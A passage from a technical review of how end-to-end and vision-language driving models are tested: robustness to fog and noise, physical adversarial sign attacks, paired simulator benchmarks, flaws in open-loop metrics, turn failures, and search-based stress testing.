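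They added random noise at four strengths, darkened or brightened the pictures, and simulated light and heavy fog, always altering the pictures from all the cameras together. They measured the average distance between the planned waypoints and the path the car in the recording took. They also measured how far each plan moved from the plan for the unaltered pictures, and checked whether the written reason changed by even one word.

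| Alteration | Mean error | Plans that moved by more than 5 m | Reasons that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 m | – | – |
| Light fog | 2.06 m | 18.1% | 16.9% |
| Noise, strength 10 | 2.01 m | 18.8% | 18.1% |
| Brightness × 1.6 | 2.06 m | 34.7% | 31.9% |
| Heavy fog | 2.09 m | 47.3% | 33.8% |
| Noise, strength 30 | 2.07 m | 48.5% | 35.0% |
| Brightness × 0.4 | 2.06 m | 51.7% | 39.0% |
| Noise, strength 50 | 2.16 m | 61.0% | 45.4% |
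| Noise, strength 70 | 2.30 m | 70.6% | 52.7% |

A rule that continued in a straight line at the car's current speed had a mean error of 6.32 metres, so Alpamayo R1 kept most of its advantage over this rule even under the heaviest noise. The model's error grew by about 0.05 metres for every 10 units of noise, although four noise levels are too few to establish that the growth is linear.

The mean error over many drives can rise only slightly even when noise moves individual plans a long way. If the plan for the clean picture ends 2 metres to the left of the human driver's path and the plan for the noisy picture ends 2 metres to the right, the error is the same but the plan has moved by 4 metres.

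Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe a movement of 5 metres as "sufficient for multi-lane departure at highway speeds". Their own formula does not support that. It treats the plan as one long list of coordinates and takes the length of the whole difference:

movement = √(*d*₁² + *d*₂² + … + *d*₆₄²)

where *d*₁ is the distance between the two plans at the first waypoint, and so on. If all 64 distances equal *d*, the result is √64 × *d* = 8*d*. A movement of 5 metres therefore means a typical distance (strictly, a root mean square) of about 0.6 metres per waypoint. If the two plans drift apart steadily from the same starting point, they end about 1.1 metres apart after 6.4 seconds. That could put a wheel over a lane marking if the difference is sideways. If it is along the road, the car merely arrives slightly earlier or later.

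The published numbers confirm this reading. The movement averages 10.2 metres over all the altered runs, which is too large to be a distance per waypoint. The distance between two plans cannot exceed the sum of their distances from the human's path, so even under the heaviest noise it can average at most 2.00 + 2.30 = 4.30 metres per waypoint.

Mild noise barely changed the mean error, and the difference was well within chance, but 18.8 per cent of the plans still moved by more than 5 metres. Some of that movement may come from the way Alpamayo R1 picks each word partly at random. The researchers reset the random seed before every run so that the clean and altered runs used the same random numbers. They conclude that sampling did not contribute to the changes. However, a tiny shift in the model's probabilities can make the same random number select a different word, and everything after that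 word may then differ too.

The researchers do not report running the clean pictures again with a different seed, which would show whether mild noise did more harm than chance. If 18 per cent of the plans moved by more than 5 metres in such a run, it did not. Two of the paper's figures suggest how much results vary between runs. For noise of strength 30, the mean error is 2.07 metres in the main results but 1.97 metres in a later comparison, a difference larger than the 0.07-metre effect of the noise. Sampling is unlikely to explain the whole rise from 18.8 to 70.6 per cent, because the random numbers were the same at every noise level.

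The alterations did the most harm when the car was following another vehicle or responding to a stop signal. Vehicle-following had the lowest error on clean pictures, 1.75 metres, but one of the largest increases under noise, 0.34 metres. Standard image filters hardly helped. The average movement was more than 21 metres, and the best of six filters reduced it by only 0.7 metres.

### A changed reason as a warning

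The plan moved by 4.1 metres on average when the written reason stayed the same and by 21.8 metres, 5.3 times as far, when the reason changed. These figures correspond to about 0.5 and 2.7 metres per waypoint. In one example, the reason on the clean picture was to keep a distance from the vehicle directly ahead. On the noisy picture, the model lost track of that vehicle and gave an equally confident reason, which was to keep driving because nothing needed attention.

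Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested whether a changed reason could serve as an alarm for plans that moved by more than 5 metres. Over all eight alterations, 83 per cent of the alarms were correct, but the alarm caught only 65 per cent of the plans that moved that far. It caught 79 per cent under mild noise and 63 per cent under the heaviest noise, where about 500 of the 1,996 plans moved that far without any change of wording. It also went off for 27 per cent of the plans that moved less than 5 metres.

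The link does not prove that the reason controls the plan. Both come from the same network, and a different random choice early in the output could change both. Forcing the model to skip the explanation did raise its mean error from 2.06 to 2.33 metres, averaged over the clean and altered pictures. But the experiment did this by cutting the model's text to a single token, roughly one word, so the comparison does not separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of text length.

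The alarm could not work on the road in this form, because a car in real fog has no clean picture to compare with. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing the reasons from one moment to the next instead. This would turn the finding into a runtime monitor, but they have not tested the idea.

### Questions about damaged pictures

In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) tested five vision-language models, including Alpamayo 1.5, a later version of Nvidia's model. They asked the models four sets of questions about pictures instead of having them plan a path. They simulated glare, fog, motion blur or a partly blocked lens in the pictures.

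The results depended heavily on the questions. On NuScenes-QA-mini, which includes questions about the number and position of objects, glare cut the accuracy of the general-purpose model Qwen3.5-9B from 42.1 to 29.5 per cent and that of Alpamayo 1.5 from 50.0 to 45.1 per cent. On DrivingVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from French driving theory tests, Qwen3.5-9B scored 55.8 per cent on clean pictures and 56.4 per cent with glare.

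The score on the theory questions may have stayed stable because a model can answer them from general knowledge of traffic rules, even when the picture is damaged. If so, the test measures little of how well the model interprets a scene. Small changes in either direction also mean little. With 1,117 questions in NuScenes-QA-mini and an accuracy near 40 per cent, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so the gain of 1 to 2 points that one model showed under every corruption could easily be chance. Qwen3.5-9B's loss of 12.6 points is well outside that margin.

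Mammen and colleagues also measured whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on NuScenes-QA-mini, the average gap between the two was 49.5 points on clean pictures and 63.4 points with glare. The model gave almost a third fewer correct answers with glare. If it was always overconfident, its average confidence barely changed, from about 92 per cent on the clean pictures to 93 per cent with glare.

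Models that researchers tuned for damaged pictures also made many mistakes. *The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning team's final score was 61.0 per cent in a 2025 contest with questions about driving scenes, some of them corrupted. These percentages are not rates of driving errors, because a car may handle a scene safely without counting the parked vans in it.

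### Patterns designed to mislead a network

Fog is the same whatever a network's weights are, but an attacker can search for the change that most harms a particular network's performance.

A digital attack alters the picture after the camera has taken it. An attacker targeting an object-recognition network looks for a small change that produces the wrong label, while one targeting a steering network tries to change the steering angle as much as possible. Priyadershi and Frtunikj cite work by Zhang and colleagues showing that such attacks can also mislead vision-language models for driving. To use a digital attack on a real car, an attacker would need access to the data travelling from the camera to the computer, and might then find easier ways to interfere with the car.

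A physical attack changes the road instead, so the pattern has to work from different distances and angles, in changing light and through whatever camera the car has. Most research on these attacks concerns traffic signs. *WIP* (2024), a work-in-progress paper, describes small stickers and laser projections as the typical methods. It introduces a reflective patch that is hard to notice and works at night, because the material reflects the headlights' light back towards the car.

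A projector can also cast a picture of a person onto the road. A camera may record what looks like a real pedestrian while lidar measures only the flat road surface, so the car's response depends on how it combines its sensor data. Even without an attacker, flashing emergency lights change the brightness of the camera image several times a second, and a detector might find a parked ambulance in one frame and miss it in the next. A tester can run a metamorphic test for this on a real road by recording the same ambulance with its lights on and off.

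### Why attacks often failed on commercial cars

Most tests of sign attacks used models from academic research. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, NDSS security conference, 2025) tested existing attacks on the sign-recognition systems of commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time against particular functions of particular systems, but they did not work reliably against others, and overall success was lower than earlier research had suggested.

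One likely reason, according to Wang and colleagues, is a common design feature they call spatial memorization. Once the system has recognised a sign, it keeps the sign in memory for that location, even if the camera stops detecting it. This makes it much harder to hide a real sign from the system than to make it detect a fake one.

A simplified calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the camera takes 20 usable pictures of a stop sign as the car approaches, an attack succeeds or fails independently in each, and the system keeps a sign in memory after recognising it once.

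- To hide the sign, the attack has to succeed in all 20 pictures. If it works 90 per cent of the time, the chance is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent.
- To fake a sign, the attack has to succeed only once. If it works 10 per cent of the time, the chance is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent.

A laboratory that counted individual pictures would rate the hiding attack at 90 per cent and the faking attack at 10 per cent, even though the faking attack succeeds more often on the road. Wang and colleagues found that the success rates of hiding and faking a sign could differ by 93.8 percentage points or more once they accounted for memory, and that success rates measured on the recognition model alone could be wrong by about 50 points for the complete system.

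The same reasoning applies to natural failures. If a network misses a sign at random in some frames, the system's memory of other frames corrects most of the errors. If a branch covers the sign during the whole approach, the network may miss it in every frame, and the system then has no detection to remember. Memory may also make a false detection persist, such as a stop sign on an advertisement. To convert an error rate per picture into an error rate per sign, an assessor needs to know how the errors cluster and how the rest of the software handles them.

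### Whether to assess attacks that nobody has mounted

Priyadershi and Frtunikj left crafted attacks out of their study for three reasons. Fog, rain and glare occur in routine driving, while attacks calculated from a network's weights remain largely academic. Safety guidance, including ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a system fault, concerns the conditions of the operational design domain. Fixed alterations are also easier for other researchers to reproduce. The Morning Paper's *DeepTest* (2018), a commentary on the work of Tian and colleagues, makes a related point by contrasting an attacker's mindset with a tester's. Finding one picture that fools a network does not show how the network behaves across all its operating conditions.

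However, Wang and colleagues note that earlier research had found physical attacks on sign recognition to be cheap and easy to deploy. The absence of attacks so far is also weak evidence about the future, because attackers choose when to act and may have had little reason to do so while driverless cars were rare. And if every car in a fleet uses the same weights, a patch on one sign could mislead all of them as they pass, whereas a sleepy human driver's mistake is not repeated in the next car.

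The two positions conflict less if an assessor separates the uses of an attack test. A crafted pattern has no natural frequency, so including it in an estimate of failures per million kilometres would make the estimate meaningless. It belongs in the assessment as a security hazard, judged by how much harm it could do and how much skill and access it requires. On that basis, a sticker that works on the complete car deserves more attention than a pattern that works only when inserted into the image data inside the computer, even if nobody has yet used such a sticker. Attack tests can also help engineers find shortcuts the network has learned. For example, if a small patch next to a sign changes how the network classifies the sign, the network is relying on something other than the sign itself.

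### Simulated weather and single frames

The review *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) reports the criticism that filters such as those in DeepTest cannot simulate complex weather. Tian and colleagues, who developed DeepTest, made its rain and fog with Adobe Photoshop and acknowledged that real conditions might not match the images exactly. DeepRoad's developers instead used a generative network, which produces more natural-looking weather but may alter other parts of the scene.

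Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. Visibility is usually defined as the distance at which an object keeps 2 per cent of its contrast. When visibility is 100 metres, a pedestrian keeps about 68 per cent of her contrast at 10 metres and about 14 per cent at 50 metres. The fog in Mammen and colleagues' tests is an uneven white layer that covers 40 to 80 per cent of the picture's intensity regardless of distance. It could hide a nearby pedestrian whom real fog would leave visible, or leave a distant car visible that real fog would hide. A network may therefore perform better or worse in such a test than it would in real fog.

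Priyadershi and Frtunikj used a more realistic, physical model of how fog scatters light. They still altered each frame separately, whereas real fog and sensor faults persist and develop over time. A developer can check any simulation against recordings from real fog on the same route. Traffic will differ between drives, so the comparison loses the main advantage of altered recordings. But if a network failed in simulated fog and coped in real fog, that would show that the simulation was at fault.

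A wrong output in one frame does not necessarily cause a crash either. At 50 km/h, a car that makes ten decisions a second travels 1.4 metres between decisions, and the next decision may correct the error. If fog makes the network wrong for two seconds straight, the car travels 28 metres on wrong outputs. The experiments on recordings described here were all open-loop tests, so they could not show whether the car would have recovered in that distance or hit something.

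## Driving in simulation: unseen scenes and the model's own errors

Closed-loop simulation can show whether a car recovers or crashes after its neural network gives a wrong output, in familiar scenes and in scenes that no fleet has recorded.

### Pairs of routes that differ in one respect

Many researchers use CARLA, an open simulator that draws its streets with a game engine. The usual CARLA benchmarks test a model on the same kinds of scenario it trained on, so a model can score well by memorising how those scenarios go. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests models on 17 classes of scenario that are new to them, such as an animal crossing the road, a car parked at an odd angle or hay bales blocking both lanes. The benchmark has 200 routes, with an average length of 219 metres.

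The routes form 100 pairs. Both routes of a pair follow the same stretch of road with the same traffic, and one of them contains a single change. For example, a pedestrian crosses in the ordinary version and a deer crosses in the changed version. Without the pair, a tester could not tell whether a model failed because of the deer or because it drives that stretch of road badly anyway. With the pair, the tester can calculate

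relative drop = (success on ordinary routes − success on changed routes) ÷ success on ordinary routes

A difference can also arise by chance, so Gerstenecker and colleagues ran every model with three random seeds. A drive counts as a success if the car completes the route without an infraction.

| Model | Input | Success, ordinary | Success, changed | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | one camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
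| UniAD | six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | one camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | true object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |

All seven models did worse on the changed routes. Their average success rate fell from 63 to 48 per cent, and the relative drop averaged 22.8 per cent across the models.

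A model with a small drop can still perform poorly. Orion had the smallest drop but succeeded on fewer changed routes than four of the other models. Percentage changes are also erratic when the starting score is very low. On the routes that require steering round an obstacle, UniAD's combined score rose by 84 per cent, but only from about 7 to 13 points out of 100.

For comparison, the researchers ran a rule-based program that reads the true state of the scene from the simulator. Its success rate fell only from 97.0 to 95.3 per cent. But they had extended the program to cover the new scenarios, so its result shows that a car can drive these routes safely, not that written rules generalise better than learned ones. A fair test of that would use a version written before anyone had thought of the scenarios.

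### New objects and new demands

Gerstenecker and colleagues sorted the 17 classes into four groups and examined the four models that did well on ordinary routes: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0. The changes below are in a combined score, the harmonic mean of the success rate and a driving score that deducts points for each infraction.

| What the changed scene requires | Example | Average change |
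|---|---|---|
| Behaviour rarely shown in training | waiting at a fully blocked road | −53.6% |
| Steering round an unfamiliar obstacle | a construction site without its warning sign | −33.6% |
| Braking for an unfamiliar object | an animal instead of a pedestrian | −7.2% |
| Ignoring something irrelevant | a construction site beside the road | −4.4% |

The models handled unfamiliar objects fairly well when braking was enough, but did much worse when they had to steer around them. TransFuser++ often failed at ordinary construction sites, scoring 33, and its score fell to 0 when the researchers removed the main warning sign. The site still blocked the lane, so the model had apparently learned to change lanes in response to the sign rather than the obstacle.

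The largest drop needs careful interpretation because the pairs in that group differ in more than appearance. The ordinary version of a blocked road is the same road with nothing on it, so part of the drop reflects how much harder it is to stop and wait for a minute than to drive along an empty street. In the animal scenes, the car has to brake in both versions, so the drop comes much closer to measuring the effect of unfamiliar appearance alone.

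In some scenes, a large wall stood across the road, usually with a photograph of a road printed on it. The scores of all four models fell from around 100 to 0. SimLingo planned a path along the printed road and correctly described a vehicle in the photograph. But the photographs can't explain all of these failures. One of the five walls showed only bricks, and a score of 0 means that the models failed there too. TransFuser++ also had lidar, which measures the distance to a wall regardless of what is printed on it.

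PlanT 2.0 has no camera. The simulator gives it the positions of objects, so its failures can't come from misreading an image. It still had the largest relative drop in success of the seven models, and its combined score fell by 69.5 per cent on fully blocked roads. When the researchers removed the cones from a construction site but left the large warning sign, its score fell from 100 to 0. When they put a single mailbox on the centre line, where it blocked nobody, the model swerved as if it were a row of cones. The overfitting in this model must therefore lie in how it turns a list of objects into a plan. A tester who checked only the object detector of a modular system could miss such a fault.

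The models with sensors had faults in both perception and planning. In one blocked-road scene, TransFuser++ detected the vehicle in its way but still planned to drive on at full speed. In another scene, the model detected nothing, even though an obstacle stood out clearly in the lidar data. HiP-AD was more likely to recognise animals with long, human-like legs, such as deer, than pigs or crocodiles.

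SimLingo writes a description of its actions before it acts. When a small group of pedestrians walked along its lane, it often described a nonexistent car or cyclist, and it hit someone in 87 per cent of these scenes. In *BLUE*, Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the same model with and without its text on the ordinary scenarios of Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark. The text improved driving on 14.5 per cent of the routes and worsened it on 23.6 per cent. They then trained a small add-on that turns the text on or off at each moment, and the success rate rose from 67.3 to 76.2 per cent. This gain was on familiar kinds of scene, so a paired test would be needed to show whether the model also became less brittle.

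The 100 pairs are divided into 17 classes, so each class has about six pairs on average. A fall to zero in one class is good evidence of a fault, but a class has too few routes to estimate how often the fault would occur.

### How developers score a single plan

Closed-loop tests take a lot of computing time, so developers mostly compare end-to-end models by scoring individual plans in an open-loop test. For years they used nuScenes, a dataset of about 1,000 recorded scenes, mainly from Boston and Singapore. The usual score was the distance between the planned path and the path the human driver took over the next three seconds.

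*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model can get an excellent score without any information about the road. Zhai and colleagues trained a small network, which they call an impractical toy, with no camera or lidar. Its input was 21 numbers giving the car's recent positions, its speed and acceleration, and a command to go left, right or straight on. Its average error was 0.29 metres, against 0.37 metres for VAD, a leading camera-based model. Its plans overlapped with other road users slightly more often, in 0.19 per cent of the samples against 0.14, but that is a difference of two or three samples out of 4,819.

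Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) explained the result in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*. The car drives straight in 73.9 per cent of the nuScenes data, so a plan that continues the present motion is usually close to what the driver did. Even after they removed the past positions, which a human driver had produced, a network without cameras had an average error of only 0.35 metres.

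Li and colleagues also tested whether VAD was using its cameras. When they replaced all the images with blank ones, it could no longer detect objects, but its plans hardly changed. When they set its speed input to 100 metres per second, its plans became absurd. VAD had learned much the same shortcut as the networks that copy the driver's last action, and the usual score rewarded this shortcut. The researchers exposed part of the problem with a new score, which measures how often a plan crosses the edge of the road. The rate was 2.9 per cent for the network without cameras and 1.6 per cent for UniAD.

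*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) argues that these findings do not make open-loop tests meaningless, because the fault lies in the choice of scenes and scores. NAVSIM, the benchmark that developers now use most, changes both. It selects scenes in which nobody could work out the future path from the past motion alone, as *FlowR2A* (2026) explains. And instead of measuring the distance to the human's path, it works out what would happen if the car followed the plan. *NAVSIM* (2024) calls this a non-reactive simulation. The model makes one plan from one recorded moment, and a program moves the car along it for four seconds while the other road users follow their recorded tracks. The score is

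score = *N* × *D* × (5*T* + 2*C* + 5*P*) ÷ 12

*N* drops to 0 if the car causes a collision, and *D* drops to 0 if it leaves the road. *T* measures whether the car keeps a safe time gap to a possible collision, *C* measures comfort and *P* measures progress, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A safe and comfortable plan with a progress of 0.8 scores (5 + 2 + 4) ÷ 12 = 0.92. A plan that hits a cyclist scores 0, even if it closely follows the human's path.

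Some evidence suggests that this score predicts closed-loop driving. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for eight model designs that had both a NAVSIM score and a Bench2Drive score. The designs ranked in nearly the same order on both, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order. The old distance error predicted driving far less well. Its correlation with the driving score would ideally be −1, since a lower error should mean better driving. Wang and colleagues report −0.36 for seven designs, and the figures in their table give only −0.14.

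Eight designs are a small sample, and the agreement depends partly on the weakest ones. Among the five with the highest NAVSIM scores, the correlation falls to 0.60. One of these, SafeDrive, had the best safety scores on NAVSIM but came last of the five in closed loop, probably because it drove so cautiously that it lost points for slowness. Wang and colleagues also cite research at Waymo which found that open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together within one family of designs, but that this relation did not hold between families.

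### Turns that models plan well and drive badly

A score can rank models correctly and still hide a manoeuvre that they all do badly. Gao and colleagues' benchmark, LaWanle, tests one of the most basic manoeuvres, a turn of about 90 degrees at a junction. It uses 269 such turns from three simulators, HUGSIM, AlpaSim and Odyssey, which rebuild real recorded drives as three-dimensional scenes and generate new camera images from the car's current position. A turn counts as failed if the car leaves the road, causes a collision, does not take the turn, stalls or never reaches the junction, but not if it runs a red light.

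Four of the six released models in the study have NAVSIM scores, and their plans succeeded on 86 to 95 per cent of NAVSIM's 2,406 turn samples. When the models had to drive, they passed an average of 36 per cent of the turns, both across all six and across those four. An asterisk in this table marks a benchmark on which the model's developers had trained it or reported its results.

| Model | AlpaSim (57 turns) | Odyssey (113 turns) | HUGSIM (99 turns) |
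|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 4% | 9% | 57% |
| AutoVLA | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| DrivoR | 13% | 38% | 54%* |
| WA-JEPA | 9% | 33% | 68%* |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 66%* | 28% | 42% |
| garage | 54%* | 41% | 51% |
| Retrained model of Gao and colleagues | 76%* | 56% | 47% |
| Replay of the human drive | 100% | 89% | 88% |

The human figures are not all 100 per cent because they come from replaying the recorded drives. On HUGSIM, the replayed car collided with vehicles that the simulator had added to the recorded scene. On Odyssey, a corner of the car sometimes crossed the mapped edge of the road by less than 0.8 metres.

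The average of 36 per cent includes turns that the models never reached, often because an earlier mistake had ended the drive. It rises to about 40 per cent if only the turns they reached are counted. Collisions with other vehicles ended only about a tenth of the failed turns. Most often, the car left the road or hit something beside it.

NAVSIM's turns are easier partly because the car is already turning when the plan begins in about half of the samples, and almost every plan continues the turn. The model also starts each plan from a position that the human driver had reached. A second version of NAVSIM adds views from shifted and rotated positions, which *Driving on Registers* (2026) describes as forcing the model to generalise beyond its training distribution. But the benchmark's designers rendered those views in advance, near the human's path, so a model never has to continue from where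 its own plan took it. Four seconds can also be too short to expose a missed turn. In one sample, the human turned 50 degrees to the right and a model planned to go almost straight on. That plan was still on the road after four seconds and scored 0.95, while a plan that made the turn scored 0.98.

Some failures come from shortcuts. WA-JEPA receives a command to turn left or right, but at T-junctions its plan changed by less than one degree when the researchers swapped the command. In its training data, the pictures and the car's motion nearly always showed which way the car was going, so the model could do well without the command. On 279 of 300 test turns from NAVSIM, it still followed the recorded turn when the command was to go straight. At a real choice of exits, the pictures do not show which one to take, and the model tends to follow the road ahead.

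DrivoR used the command mainly at low speed, probably because human drivers have usually slowed down by the time they turn. The researchers retested DrivoR on 110 turns it had missed, this time giving it a false speed reading of 2 metres per second. It took 63 of the turns and completed 33 without a failure.

### A few degrees at the junction

Gao and colleagues drove each HUGSIM turn from eight slightly different starts to find out where turns go wrong. Some starts were half a metre to one side, 3 degrees off in heading, or 1 metre per second faster or slower. For most models, 23 to 41 per cent of the turns passed from some starts and failed from others.

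The approach to the junction did not explain the difference. Ten metres before the junction, four out of five starts had headings within 2 degrees of the successful ones, and two-fifths of those still failed. The researchers paired failed drives with successful drives of the same turn. Before the junction, the failed drive was further off the human's heading in only about half of the pairs. Five metres past the junction entry, it was further off in 82 per cent.

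This comparison shows when the drives separate, but not whether the heading error causes the failure. For that, the researchers changed the car's position or heading themselves, on turns that a model otherwise passed:

- They rotated the car by 4 degrees at the junction entry. The rotation made garage fail 3 of 17 turns, their own model 5 of 27 and WA-JEPA 14 of 44.
- They shifted the car sideways by 5 centimetres without rotating it. This caused 1 failure in 176 runs.

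For each model, only rotations in one direction caused failures. Garage and the researchers' own model failed when the car pointed towards the inside of the turn, and WA-JEPA failed when it pointed towards the outside.

The sideways shift is a check that interfering with the simulation does not itself make turns fail. It is too small for a fair comparison between position and heading, because an uncorrected heading error of 4 degrees moves the car about 70 centimetres sideways within 10 metres.

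The researchers also tried the reverse on turns that had failed. Each time the model produced a plan, they measured how far the car's heading was from the human's path and rotated the plan by that angle, typically 1 or 2 degrees, to correct the difference. This rescued 36 of 71 failed turns, while rotating the plan by the same angle in a random direction rescued 3. The models had therefore often corrected their heading slightly too little, but this leaves about half of the failures unexplained. The method can't work on the road because it needs the path of a human who has already driven the turn.

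The results fit the theory of compounding errors, but the theory does not describe where models recover. The models corrected most of their errors on the approach to the junction but not inside it. An assessor who tested recovery only on straight roads would therefore overestimate it.

### Retraining a model on its own driving

If the trouble comes from situations the model itself creates, training on those situations should help. Gao and colleagues tried this with the model from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. Openpilot is designed to keep a car in its lane, so the model was poor at turns at first. They retrained 5 per cent of its weights in two stages, first by having it imitate recordings of human drivers and then by using DAgger with a program as the expert.

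On AlpaSim, the pass rate rose from 19 to 51 per cent after the first stage and to 76 per cent after the second. The second stage took place mainly in AlpaSim, on scenes that were not in the test, but over both stages the pass rate also rose from 11 to 56 per cent on Odyssey and from 3 to 47 per cent on HUGSIM.

The second stage had also added a hand-written program that sets the car's speed, and that program could have produced the gain, so the researchers removed each part in turn. Without the speed program, the overall AlpaSim score fell but the number of turns passed stayed about the same. Without the examples from the model's own driving, the share of turns passed fell by 9 to 15 percentage points on each benchmark. Training on the model's own mistakes therefore helped, although ordinary imitation in the first stage had contributed more on AlpaSim.

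The next experiment shows why such studies need controls. The researchers pushed the car off its line at junctions, recorded the way back and trained the model further on these recoveries. The model then completed 23 of 27 turns with a similar push, while a control model trained for just as long on the old data completed 14. But on turns without a push, the recovery training did not improve results on any benchmark, and it lowered the HUGSIM score by 17 points. The model had partly learned to correct itself by following the navigation route, which on Odyssey often lies metres outside the lane.

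The researchers then shifted the route at random during training so that the model would rely on it less. Two versions of this training gained 8 and 9 points on Odyssey. The researchers concluded that most of the gain came from training for longer, because the control improved by a similar amount, with no new data, when it was given as many training steps. They ran the full-length control for only one of the three seeds, so the shifted routes may still have helped slightly.

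### An advantage at home

Asterisks in the table mark the home benchmarks of five models. These models passed 64 per cent of the turns on their home benchmarks and 36 per cent on the other two. One of the five is the researchers' own model, but the gap is just as large without it (61 per cent against 32).

This looks like overfitting in the broad sense, but to a simulator rather than a city. It can happen even if the model never trained on the test scenes. If developers try twenty versions of a model and keep the one that scores best on AlpaSim, they have fitted their choice to AlpaSim. The pass rate of Alpamayo 1.5 fell from 66 per cent on AlpaSim to 28 per cent on Odyssey, although none of the AlpaSim turns was in its training data, as far as anyone could check.

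Other explanations could account for part of the gap:

- The turns on HUGSIM may simply be easier for these models. UniAD has no home benchmark and passed 57 per cent there, more than DrivoR, which is at home on HUGSIM.
- Developers may choose to publish results on a benchmark where their model already does well. The model would then have a home advantage even if nobody had tuned it.
- The cameras differ. Away from home, the researchers sometimes had to construct a model's usual camera views from other cameras, which left parts of some pictures black.
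- Chance plays a role. For garage, the difference between home and away was too small to rule it out.

AlpaSim provides the strongest evidence that models fit to their home simulator. The three models whose home simulator it is passed between 54 and 76 per cent of its turns, while none of the other four passed more than 19 per cent. However, Alpamayo 1.5 and garage also trained on recordings from the collection that AlpaSim's scenes come from, so they may have fitted the cameras and streets of that collection more than the benchmark itself. For a safety assessment, this distinction matters less than the size of the drop, because a developer's result on its model's home simulator is likely to overstate how well the model will do on another simulator, and perhaps on the road.

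A benchmark's overall score can hide all this. WA-JEPA and garage both scored 0.46 on HUGSIM, although WA-JEPA passed 68 per cent of the turns and garage passed 51 per cent. HUGSIM adds vehicles to 81 per cent of its scenarios, and some of these vehicles are programmed to steer into the car, so the score depends mostly on how a model reacts to them. Gao and colleagues recommend reporting the success rate for each manoeuvre alongside the overall score.

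### What a simulated result can prove

CARLA's streets look like those in a video game. Gerstenecker and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to real roads, but they argue that a model has to be robust in CARLA before it can be robust in reality. That holds for a model trained in CARLA, as theirs was, but a model trained only on real pictures might fail in CARLA because of the graphics and still drive well on a real street.

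Simulators that rebuild recorded drives look much more realistic. Gao and colleagues compared garage's plans for real and rendered pictures from the same positions inside junctions. About 2 or 3 per cent of the plans were wrong in both cases, so poor rendering probably did not cause garage's failures. However, they checked only positions where the recording car had been. The situations that matter most in a closed-loop test are those where the car has drifted off the recorded path, and the simulator then has to render pictures from positions that no camera occupied.

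The other road users are less realistic. In AlpaSim they follow their recorded tracks whatever the car does, so a cautious model that slows down is often hit from behind. In a few other respects, too, a result depends on the simulator:

- Time can stand still while the model computes. Ling and colleagues measured about 1.4 seconds of computing for each of SimLingo's decisions. A real car at 50 km/h would travel 19 metres in that time.
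- A separate program turns the plan into steering. When Gao and colleagues replaced this program on Odyssey, their model passed only 6 of 12 turns that it had passed before.
- Simulators contain ordinary software errors. The researchers had to correct several before their tests, including one in HUGSIM that garbled the heading the car was supposed to follow.

The models also differ from the systems that companies operate. SimLingo drives with a single front camera, whereas Waymo's cars have several kinds of sensor and a further check on each plan. The failure rates in these studies therefore can't be used to estimate how often a Waymo or a Tesla would leave the road at a junction. But the companies' systems may have the same kind of fault, because any planner that trains on recorded driving could learn to react to cones instead of obstacles. A company can check for this by running the same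 paired tests on its own system.

To learn whether a simulator predicts real failures, a developer has to drive the same model through the same scenes in the simulator and on a test track, which neither of the two studies did. Comparing failure rates is not enough, because the model could fail on different turns in each. For example, a model might fail 30 of 100 turns in the simulator and 30 of the same 100 on the track. If 25 of the failed turns are the same, the simulator predicted most of the real failures. If only 9 are the same, it predicted them no better than chance, because two random sets of 30 turns would share 9 on average.

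## Searching for failures, measuring coverage and proving robustness

Researchers chose every scene in the tests described so far, from heavy fog to a deer on the road. A learned driving function can also fail in scenes that nobody would think to list, and a program can search for these in a simulator. Other methods estimate how often failures would occur in normal traffic, measure how much a set of tests covers, or prove that a network cannot fail within stated limits.

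### How a search finds a crash

Take a vehicle that cuts in front of the car on a motorway. A search-based test has five steps:

1. The tester chooses parameters, such as the other vehicle's speed, the gap it leaves and the moment it moves over, and sets a range for each.
2. A simulator runs the scene with one set of values while the driving system controls the car.
3. A cost function turns the run into a number, for example the smallest distance between the two vehicles.
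4. A search algorithm picks the next values. It might keep the ten closest calls out of a hundred runs, vary them slightly and run them again.
5. A filter discards the collisions that no driver could have avoided.

Five parameters with 20 values each give 3.2 million combinations, too many to run one by one. The cost function makes the search practical by steering it from each near miss towards more dangerous combinations. But the search can then get stuck near one kind of crash and miss other kinds.

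Adaptive stress testing extends the search to every moment of the drive. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe a program that chooses the disturbances at each time step, such as a pedestrian's next movement or the error in a sensor reading. The program looks for the most likely series of disturbances that ends in a failure. If *x* is a disturbance and *s* is the state of the simulation, it maximises

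*p*(*x*₁ | *s*₁) × *p*(*x*₂ | *s*₂) × … × *p*(*x*ₙ | *s*ₙ), provided that the run ends in a failure

The program learns by trial and error from a reward. At each step it receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so unusual disturbances earn less reward. At the end it receives a bonus if the car crashed, or a penalty equal to the distance by which the car avoided a crash.

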